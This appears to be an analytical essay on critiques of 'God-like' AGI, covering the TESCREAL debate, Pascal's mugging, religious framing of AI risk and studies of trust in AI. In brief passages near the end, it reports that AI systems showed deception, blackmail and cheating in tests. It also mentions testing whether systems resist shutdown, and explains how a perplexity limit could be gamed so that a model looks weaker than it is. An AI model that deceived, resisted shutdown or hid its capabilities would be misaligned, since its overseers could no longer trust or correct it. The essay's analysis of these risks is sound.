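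Critics can object to these utopian plans without tracing their intellectual ancestry. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which builds on the work of Gebru and Torres, argues that the humanity in the plans does not include Black and marginalised people. Gebru asked her Stanford audience, "utopia for whom?" Anyone who promises to benefit all of humanity should answer that question.

### What started the race to AGI, and what keeps it going?

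Torres told Hendrix that the profit motive explains most of what an oil company does, but only half, or perhaps less, of what the AI companies do. The rest, on this view, comes from how the companies began. Shane Legg suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" for a book that Goertzel co-edited in 2007. Three years later Legg co-founded DeepMind, and his co-founder Demis Hassabis secured money from Thiel at Thiel's mansion after a conference on the Singularity. Altman has said that Yudkowsky got "many of us interested in AGI" and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding in 2021, including $500 million from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist.

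All this is strong evidence about who launched the companies and why. Torres goes further and thinks it almost certain that nobody would be discussing AGI today without these ideologies. That is harder to believe, because the workshop proposal that launched the field of artificial intelligence in 1955, two years before Huxley's essay on transhumanism, already aimed at machines capable of the most advanced human thought. After decades of disappointment, many researchers avoided discussing this goal, and the movement was responsible for reviving it while it was unfashionable.

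Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, makes a related complaint. He told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and ignores many other strands in the history of AI. He also said that Gebru and Torres discourage serious engagement by using social media to attack people who disagree with them. Without addressing the missing strands, Torres answered that the framework is new and that more people are using it. Torres also defended the polemics, saying there was good reason to be upset about a movement so dangerous and powerful.

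Gebru acknowledges one of those strands. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work on neural networks underlies today's systems, were not part of the bundle, and she says the current race came from a merger between researchers like them and people who were. She was dismayed when Bengio began to warn of existential risk after talking to Max Tegmark, and she took this as a sign of a secular religion. She may be right, but a scientist who had simply heard a good argument would have acted the same way.

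Financial motives also matter more now than they did in 2010. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have put billions of dollars into AGI companies and, as Torres accepts, expect to make billions back. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes how AGI companies have made the technology's transformative power central to their pitch to investors. Investors can back these companies for the return without having any view about posthumans.

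In *TESCREAL*, a later entry for an Oxford encyclopedia, Torres still holds that the ideologies "inspired, launched, sustained, and accelerated" the race. The founding histories support "inspired" and "launched", but "sustained" needs evidence that the companies would slow down if the believers left, which those histories can't provide. Torres also writes that, according to the movement's philosophy, humanity must build AGI as quickly as possible while keeping it under its builders' control, but Yudkowsky, one of the movement's central figures, wants the research to stop.

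### Can anyone test a machine meant to do everything?

Engineers normally test a product against the job it is supposed to do. If a program detects one disease from scans, testers can run it on scans from patients whose diagnosis they know, count its mistakes and work out which patients it is unsuitable for. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can do this for AGI, because AGI has no defined job. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describe it as an algorithm for learning and acting in any environment. No list of tests could cover every environment, so nobody could say in advance what the system should not be used for.

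Their example is Galactica, a language model that Meta released in 2022 and advertised for summarising papers, solving maths problems "and more". Meta withdrew the public demo after three days, when users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects including crushed glass.

Gebru and Torres urge researchers to work instead on "defined tasks for which we can develop safety protocols". Such a system might identify a crop disease or translate one language. They mention Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages. Its chief technology officer said investors had walked away because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete. At the time, the big companies' models performed poorly in those languages. Jenna Burrell, one of the editors of the special issue, told Hendrix that the alternative was traditional engineering, in which people start with a problem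 in a particular field and apply AI to it.

This argument does not depend on the claims about eugenics or paradise, since general-purpose machines would be just as hard to test whatever their makers believed. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) proposes the same remedy for a different reason, the problems that AGI creates as a research goal. Even members of the bundle can accept the argument. In *Two important recent AI talks*, a poster on the Effective Altruism Forum expected many readers there to agree with the part of Gebru's talk on why AGI is inherently unsafe. That is only one person's guess, but it is plausible, since Yudkowsky, who agrees with Gebru on very little else, also says that nobody knows how to build AGI safely.

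The argument conflates two problems. One is that AGI is undefined, which a company could fix by choosing a definition and sticking to it. The other is that AGI is general, which no definition can fix because AGI is meant to be able to do almost anything. General-purpose models have improved enormously since Galactica, but improving a model does not give its developers a complete list of the ways people will use it.

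Still, testers can learn a lot from an incomplete test. They can check whether a general system will help somebody make a weapon or resist being switched off, and a hospital can test it for a particular purpose before using it that way. These tests can reveal a danger, although passing them can't prove that the system is safe for everything else. A narrow purpose doesn't guarantee safety either, since a program built only to design poisons would have a well-defined task. Gebru and Torres are right that nobody can certify a machine as safe for every use, and this is the strongest of their four claims, but it gives less support to the idea that testing such a machine is pointless.

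Gebru's advice to developers not to try to build a God, which Hogarth quotes, belongs with this argument. At Stanford in February 2023 she asked why anyone would attempt to build an "undefined system that kind of sounds like a god". She objects that a machine supposed to know and do everything has no specification, and recommends "well-scoped, well-defined systems" instead. The Vatican objects to a machine-god because people would worship it, but Gebru's advice does not depend on any view of religion.

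### A heaven built by technology

Gebru and Torres find the same two expectations throughout the bundle, a utopia if AGI goes well and an apocalypse if it goes badly. Torres develops the religious charge most fully in other writings and interviews. In an article that Brennan quotes, Torres calls TESCREALism a secular religion "in which 'heaven' is something we create ourselves, in this world", and attributes it to atheists who missed the meaning and hope that religion provides. The parallels Torres listed for Religion News Service in 2026 include immortality, an end to suffering and "a heaven in the literal heavens". The Singularity resembles the Rapture, when some Christians expect Jesus to take believers to heaven, and people who have their bodies frozen after death hope for resurrection. Geraci had already found much of this in Moravec and Kurzweil. In the encyclopedia entry, Torres describes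 a "grand eschatological vision", meaning a vision of humanity's final destiny, in which posthumans colonise the universe and a superintelligence engineers paradise.

Gebru has also called the movement a secular religion, for a reason to do with money. She said at the Truthdig event that it suits billionaires because it asks them to save humanity and never tells them to give their money away.

Brennan answers that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister about it. If working together for a better world is enough to make a religion, Brennan is "all for religion". This is a good reply to the remark about atheists who missed having a purpose, but it doesn't address immortality or resurrection, which were not in the humanists' programme. The test Geraci used in 2024 was whether a belief promises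 that humans will become immortal and godlike. Much of transhumanism and Cosmism is religious by that test, but an effective altruist who gives a fifth of their salary for malaria nets is not, even if they also worry about AI.

Van Geuns has a different objection, which is that Torres uses the phrase "secular religion" to accuse people who claim to follow logic and science of really following a faith. Scholars of religion, she argues, learn early that trying to rescue dupes usually hides more than it reveals. She would rather treat the phrase as "not a gotcha but a guidepost", a sign that somebody is making promises about the future that deserve a closer look.

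Van Geuns's own analysis goes back to Galton, who wrote in 1904 that eugenics should become "an orthodox religious tenet of the future". He wanted science to take over religion's authority and speed humanity along the course it was already on. Van Geuns sees the same promise when Altman thanks earlier generations for building the "scaffolding" of progress, and when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that AI will get humanity more quickly to where it was already headed. The difference this time, she points out, is that companies turn the intelligence people built up together over centuries into training data, then rent it back by subscription. This raises the question of who owns that intelligence, which critics would not reach if they stopped at calling the belief in AI a religion.

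Torres thinks the resemblance matters because utopias can be dangerous. They left longtermism partly because they had read about utopian movements that turned violent. They ask what would be ruled out if the end is paradise and the end justifies the means. Brennan replies that Torres has found little evidence of anyone acting on this reasoning. 80,000 Hours, the effective altruists' careers service, advises against taking harmful jobs, and Open Philanthropy, their largest funder, divides its money between helping present and future people.

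In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco. Prosecutors have charged a 20-year-old man who had cited Yudkowsky's influence in an interview. His parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness, and safety advocates overwhelmingly condemned the attack. If the charges are true, he seems to have been motivated by fear of extinction rather than hope of paradise, so the case fits Torres's theory poorly. Andreessen also used religious language, blaming an "apocalypse cult", although Torres would apply the religious charge to him as well.

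Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Someone who believes AI might drive humanity extinct within 30 years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change. Brennan writes that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it." Most people who fear AI expect it soon, so they don't need arguments about tiny probabilities and trillions of unborn people. But Brennan contradicts this at the end of the essay by saying that the disagreement is "entirely and exclusively about what the utopia ought to look like", which is a question of values.

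Facts won't settle every part of this dispute, because Torres and Brennan could agree on every prediction about mind uploading and still disagree about whether anyone had survived it. Torres told Religion News Service that even the best outcome of the AGI race would eliminate our species. Brennan, who calls Yudkowsky one of the most "anti-death" people they have ever met, thinks that an upload with a person's memories and personality could still be that person.

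Brennan's argument is stronger on the risk itself. Someone who sees a one in ten chance that AI will kill everyone within 30 years has enough reason to be alarmed, whether or not they care about colonizing space. Whether one in ten is a sensible figure depends on evidence about AI, not on Huxley's presidency of the Eugenics Society or the resemblance to Christianity.

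## Does the language distort reasoning about risk?

Religious language could still affect how people weigh that evidence. Someone who hears "God-like" may picture a machine without limits, treat the stakes as infinite or defer to the people building it. Others may stop listening because the term sounds like preaching.

### Unlimited power

Hogarth describes God-like AI as developing autonomously, and he writes of "infinite self-improvement". The idea is that an AI able to do AI research could build a better version of itself, which could then build a better one still. How far this goes depends on how much each version improves on the last.

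Suppose a system's first round of self-improvement adds one unit, and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The gains are 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. They total about 1.998 after ten rounds and never exceed 2, even if the system keeps improving itself forever. If each round added nine tenths of the previous gain, the limit would be ten units. In general, when each gain is a fixed fraction *r* of the last one, with *r* less than 1, the total approaches 1/(1 − *r*) times the first gain.

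If *r* is greater than 1, the gains grow. With *r* at 1.1, fifty rounds add up to more than 1,100 times the first gain. The arithmetic puts no limit on this growth, but physical constraints would. Dario Amodei of Anthropic lists the likely obstacles in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on the benefits of AI. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, so experiments on them take time however clever the experimenter is. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. Computation needs a minimum amount of energy for every bit it erases. Amodei writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He expects a very intelligent system to find ways around some of these limits, for example by helping to build a bigger particle accelerator, but not around the laws of physics.

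Nobody knows what *r* would be, or whether it would stay the same from one round to the next. But the machine could be dangerous well short of infinite intelligence. In a later essay on the risks, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei imagines a country of 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to think ten times as fast as we do. He believes this country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, though its people are not omnipotent and are bound by the speed of light. A proof that self-improvement must level off would therefore show that "infinite" is the wrong word, but not that the machine would level off at a safe point.

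### Boundless stakes

In the 17th century, Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven made it rational to bet on God. Philosophers have since turned his argument into a paradox called *Pascal's mugging*. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a huge reward. You don't believe him. But if you multiply the reward by the tiny chance that he is honest, handing over your wallet will seem worthwhile as long as he promises enough.

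Critics suspect that the case for worrying about AI works in the same way, and some versions of it do. Suppose a project has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10<sup>30</sup> future lives. Its expected benefit is 10<sup>18</sup> lives saved, although it will almost certainly achieve nothing. A 10% chance that AI kills the 8 billion people now alive is an expected loss of 800 million lives. By expected value, the project is more than a billion times as important as eliminating that risk.

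If we count only people alive today, the trillion-to-one project can save at most 8 billion people, so its expected benefit falls to 0.008 of a life. The second case doesn't depend on boundless stakes as the first does, so its expected loss is still 800 million lives.

Brennan says that no significant number of people have reshaped their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance of advanced AI. Philosophers in the movement do debate Pascal's mugging, but they generally treat it as an unwelcome paradox and try to resolve it. Brennan adds that the fallibility of human reasoning is a practical reason to reject monstrous conclusions. Someone who calculates that a minute chance of preventing extinction justifies an atrocity is much more likely to have made a mistake than to be right.

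The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, also thinks the comparison with Pascal's mugging fails, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. In one survey of machine learning researchers, cited in Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as extinction. That figure is an opinion, but it would have to be too high by a factor of billions for the risk to be as improbable as the mugger's threat.

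Price holds that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. As a rough standard he uses commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he says the acceptable risk for a technology that could wipe out the species should be no higher. This rule works well for deciding what to investigate, but it would be very hard to use for deciding what to permit, since nobody could show that any really new technology was that safe.

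Tiny probabilities do reappear when one person asks how much difference they can make. If a donation lowers the risk of extinction by one part in a trillion, its expected benefit to people now living is again 0.008 of a life. But the danger can be substantial even if one person can do very little to prevent it, much as an election in a large country can be important even though a single vote is very unlikely to decide it.

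Religious language makes risk harder to reason about by suggesting that the stakes are infinite on both sides. If a superintelligence could bring either eternal paradise or eternal ruin, an enthusiast can call every day of delay an infinite loss, and a worrier can say the same about every day of haste. Weighing the outcomes by probability can't settle the argument, because any nonzero probability of an infinite outcome still gives an infinite expected value. If people instead state the stakes as a finite number, such as 8 billion lives, and attach a probability, they can at least work out what they disagree about.

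### Authority for the builders

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that predictions of machine gods give authority to the people building the machines. O'Sullivan says that by warning of catastrophe, the heads of AI companies become humanity's "reluctant guardians" and can cite the scale of the danger to ask for enormous investment and very little regulation. When technology leaders say that nobody can stop progress, O'Sullivan writes, "what they mean is, you can't stop us". This talk of inevitability also helps them, because if AGI is coming whatever anyone does, the only question left is who should build it.

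One of O'Sullivan's examples is the OpenAI board's attempt to fire Sam Altman in November 2023 over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had no formal control over the board, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman came back, and the board members who had opposed him resigned. This is good evidence that the company's own overseers couldn't control it, but weaker evidence about religious language. An investor with billions at stake would probably have done the same in another industry, and O'Sullivan concludes that the affair was about profit.

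The danger of a machine does not imply that its builders should control it. The physicists who built the atomic bomb did not keep control of it, and Hogarth called AI "God-like" to argue that governments should take the work out of private hands. The companies benefit from the further claim that only they can be trusted, and they can make that claim without religious language.

Amodei shares part of O'Sullivan's complaint. In the 2024 essay he says he is often put off by public figures, including AI company leaders, who talk as if it were their mission to bring about the new world single-handedly, "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He thinks it is dangerous to see companies as shaping the world on their own, or to view practical technological goals in religious terms. Yet the 2026 essay describes humanity's encounter with powerful AI as "a rite of passage, both turbulent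 and inevitable". By O'Sullivan's standard this is still prophecy, though without the prophet's tone. Amodei argues that the encounter is inevitable because he sees no way to persuade autocracies to stop, or to enforce an agreement if they said yes. He also supports slowing them down by a few years through controls on chip exports. People can dispute both the argument and the policy without discussing religion.

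O'Sullivan also claims that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from people AI is harming now, such as warehouse workers under algorithmic surveillance and low-paid content moderators who view images of abuse. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested a version of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed only in content. All participants then rated the risks.

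The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. In the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher among people who had read about extinction, which was not significant either. Every group in the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

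This is fairly strong evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make readers forget about bias or job losses. But O'Sullivan's complaint is largely about governments, which he says have set up taskforces for hypothetical systems while labour law falls behind. Survey respondents can rate both dangers highly, so the experiments did not measure how a ministry would divide its limited budget and staff between them.

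### Dismissing the warning

Religious language can also lead people to take the risk too lightly. In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Ruby Thelot (2026) identifies six stages in stories about the end of the world: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. Thelot finds all six in predictions about AI, with the researcher who solves alignment as the rescuer. The essay concludes that policymakers should give the warnings less weight and read them as old fears resurfacing.

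Arguing like this means judging an idea by its origin, which is the genetic fallacy or something close to it. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accepted the ring because it explained how benzene behaves, and the snake's history as a religious symbol would have been a bad reason to reject it. Geraci, whose work Thelot cites, found much the same resemblance and took no side on whether the predictions would come true.

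Thelot's own example of a non-religious rescue shows the problem: scientists work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. An actual asteroid on course for Earth would produce a prophecy, a threat to survival and a search for rescuers, and fitting that pattern would not make the danger any less real.

Thelot also mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted apocalypses. This long record of failure is better evidence than a resemblance, and it is a reason to distrust any prophet who offers only a date. But most of the predictions on the list are religious, and their failure is weak evidence against predictions based on how machines behave. Also, a list of predicted extinctions can contain only failures, because nobody would be left to record a success.

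In his *Washington Post* column *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith*, Geoff Shullenberger (2026) compares the rivalry between AI companies to the feuds of splinter sects. He describes Eliezer Yudkowsky as a prophet who never attended college, and quotes his teenage declaration that the pursuit of superintelligence was "the Interim Meaning of Life". These details are a fair reason not to accept Yudkowsky's conclusions on trust, but they don't count against the same conclusions when they come from Geoffrey Hinton or Stuart Russell, who have extensive training. Yudkowsky also later turned against the pursuit of superintelligence, so a wish for paradise is a poor explanation of what he believes now.

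A better argument from motive is that people who badly want something to be true may say it is true whether or not they have good evidence, in which case their saying so should count for less. Jon Lindsay begins *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025) with a suspicion of this kind, prompted by the "white hot" excitement about AGI.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a motive matters. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a certain AI system is dangerous. A careful expert would warn you 90% of the time if it were dangerous and 10% of the time if it were safe, so a warning from this expert should raise your estimate to 50%. Someone who loves stories about the end of the world would warn you 90% of the time if it were dangerous and 80% of the time if it were safe, so a warning from this person should raise your estimate only to about 11%. The motive makes the warning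 almost worthless as evidence, but it gives you no reason to think the system is safe, so your estimate should not fall below 10%.

A motive is therefore a reason to check the evidence more carefully, and especially to look for evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's word. Amodei says that AI systems have shown deception, blackmail and cheating in tests. He has a motive too, because he runs a company that markets itself as careful, but other people can repeat the tests. The same scrutiny applies to those who say there is nothing to fear, many of whom would lose money if governments restricted AI.

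Price cites the *Challenger* disaster as an example of what can happen when people judge the messenger. The day before the space shuttle launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets argued for hours against launching because the seals might fail in the cold. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their recommendation. The engineers' managers overruled them, and seven people died. The engineers were right because of how cold affects rubber. Plenty of unwelcome warnings are wrong, so the meeting needed to consider that evidence rather than how welcome the warning was.

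Amodei thinks religious language has already done this kind of damage. In the 2026 essay he warns against "doomerism", which he uses to mean both the belief that doom is inevitable and "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way". His impression is that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, using off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and calling for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He says a backlash followed, and that by 2026 politicians were more interested in AI's opportunities than its risks, although the danger was closer. He considers prophecies of salvation and doom unhelpful for basically the same reasons.

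The timing fits Amodei's account, but it also fits another explanation he gives near the end of the essay, which is that AI is worth trillions of dollars a year, so even simple restraints are hard to pass. With that much money at stake, politicians might have lost interest in the risks however soberly anyone had described them. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objects that Amodei is "striking down anyone who speaks too plainly". If people come to treat every mention of extinction as religious, those who expect extinction will have no acceptable way to say so. Amodei does not go that far in practice. He rejects the claim that AI will inevitably seek power, but still describes intelligent, persistent and poorly controlled systems as "a recipe for existential danger".

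### Experiments on God and AI

No published experiment seems to have tested the phrase "God-like AI" itself. A simple one would describe the same system to one group as "God-like" and to another as "far more capable than people", then compare the groups' risk estimates and trust in the company. The closest studies look at whether religious thoughts or habits make people more willing to take a machine's advice.

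*Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023) reports eight experiments with 2,462 participants. According to the Fuqua School of Business' *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*, the researchers asked some people to write about what God meant to them and played religious music to others in a dental clinic's waiting room. Those who had God in mind were more willing to consider an AI's recommendations on films, investments and dental treatment. They did not come to prefer AI to human advisers, but Cutright said the choice moved closer to 50/50 in many situations. The researchers argued that thinking about God made people feel small and reminded them that humans make mistakes. They also tested whether people accepted AI because it seemed as mysterious as God, and found no support for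 this.

The finding has not held up well. Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, repeated the five online experiments, following the original procedures closely. FORRT's *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists the attempt as a failure. None of the effects differed statistically from zero. In four of the five experiments, the effect size *r* was between 0.00 and 0.03, where 0 means no effect and 1 a perfect relationship. Karataş and Cutright (2024), in *Reply to Moore et al*, answered that the effect depends on whether participants do the God task properly and on what they already think of AI. Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments or the original paper's analysis of financial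 advice in 21 countries. Even so, it would be unwise to base an argument about "God-like AI" on this effect.

Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, surveyed 695 Americans in two studies and found that more religious participants were more open to asking chatbots for moral advice. The main reason seemed to be that they sought moral advice from more sources in general. A belief that chatbots have moral authority, which is closer to what the Vatican fears, accounted for a smaller part of the link. But the studies are correlational, and participants were thinking of ordinary chatbots.

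*Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (2023) includes an experiment in which 1,400 people read about advances in either AI or other sciences, to test whether learning about AI weakened religious conviction. The researchers deliberately avoided prompting anyone to think of AI as God-like because that might have influenced the answers about religion. They evidently thought the comparison could affect people, but nobody has measured how much.

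### A number in place of a god

People who disagree about godlike AI could argue about a measurable quantity instead. If AI companies agreed on capability limits that each could pass only after showing it had adequate safeguards, they would need a way to measure capability. One candidate is *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

"God-like" has no units, but researchers can measure how well a language model predicts text with a score called perplexity. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next word. If it always gave the correct word a probability of one in four, its perplexity would be 4, the same as if it were choosing at random among four options. Lower scores are better. A model that predicted every word correctly and with certainty would score 1, but real writing is too unpredictable for that. Two laboratories can run the same passage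 through their models and compare the results, which partly answers Gebru and Torres's complaint that nobody can test an undefined system.

Perplexity would make a poor limit on its own, though, because predicting text is only part of what makes a model capable. A company could also game the measure by leaving text similar to the test out of the training data, so that the model looked weaker than it was. And a limit on perplexity might push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. This can make a model much better at carrying out a plan without improving its prediction of the next word, so a company could stay under the limit while its systems became more dangerous.

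The choice of scale also affects the earlier arithmetic about self-improvement. Perplexity has a floor, so gains on it must eventually shrink, but a small improvement in prediction might let a model do something it couldn't do before. A regulator watching only perplexity could see progress levelling off while the model's ability to break into computer networks was still growing, and would need to test for that ability directly.
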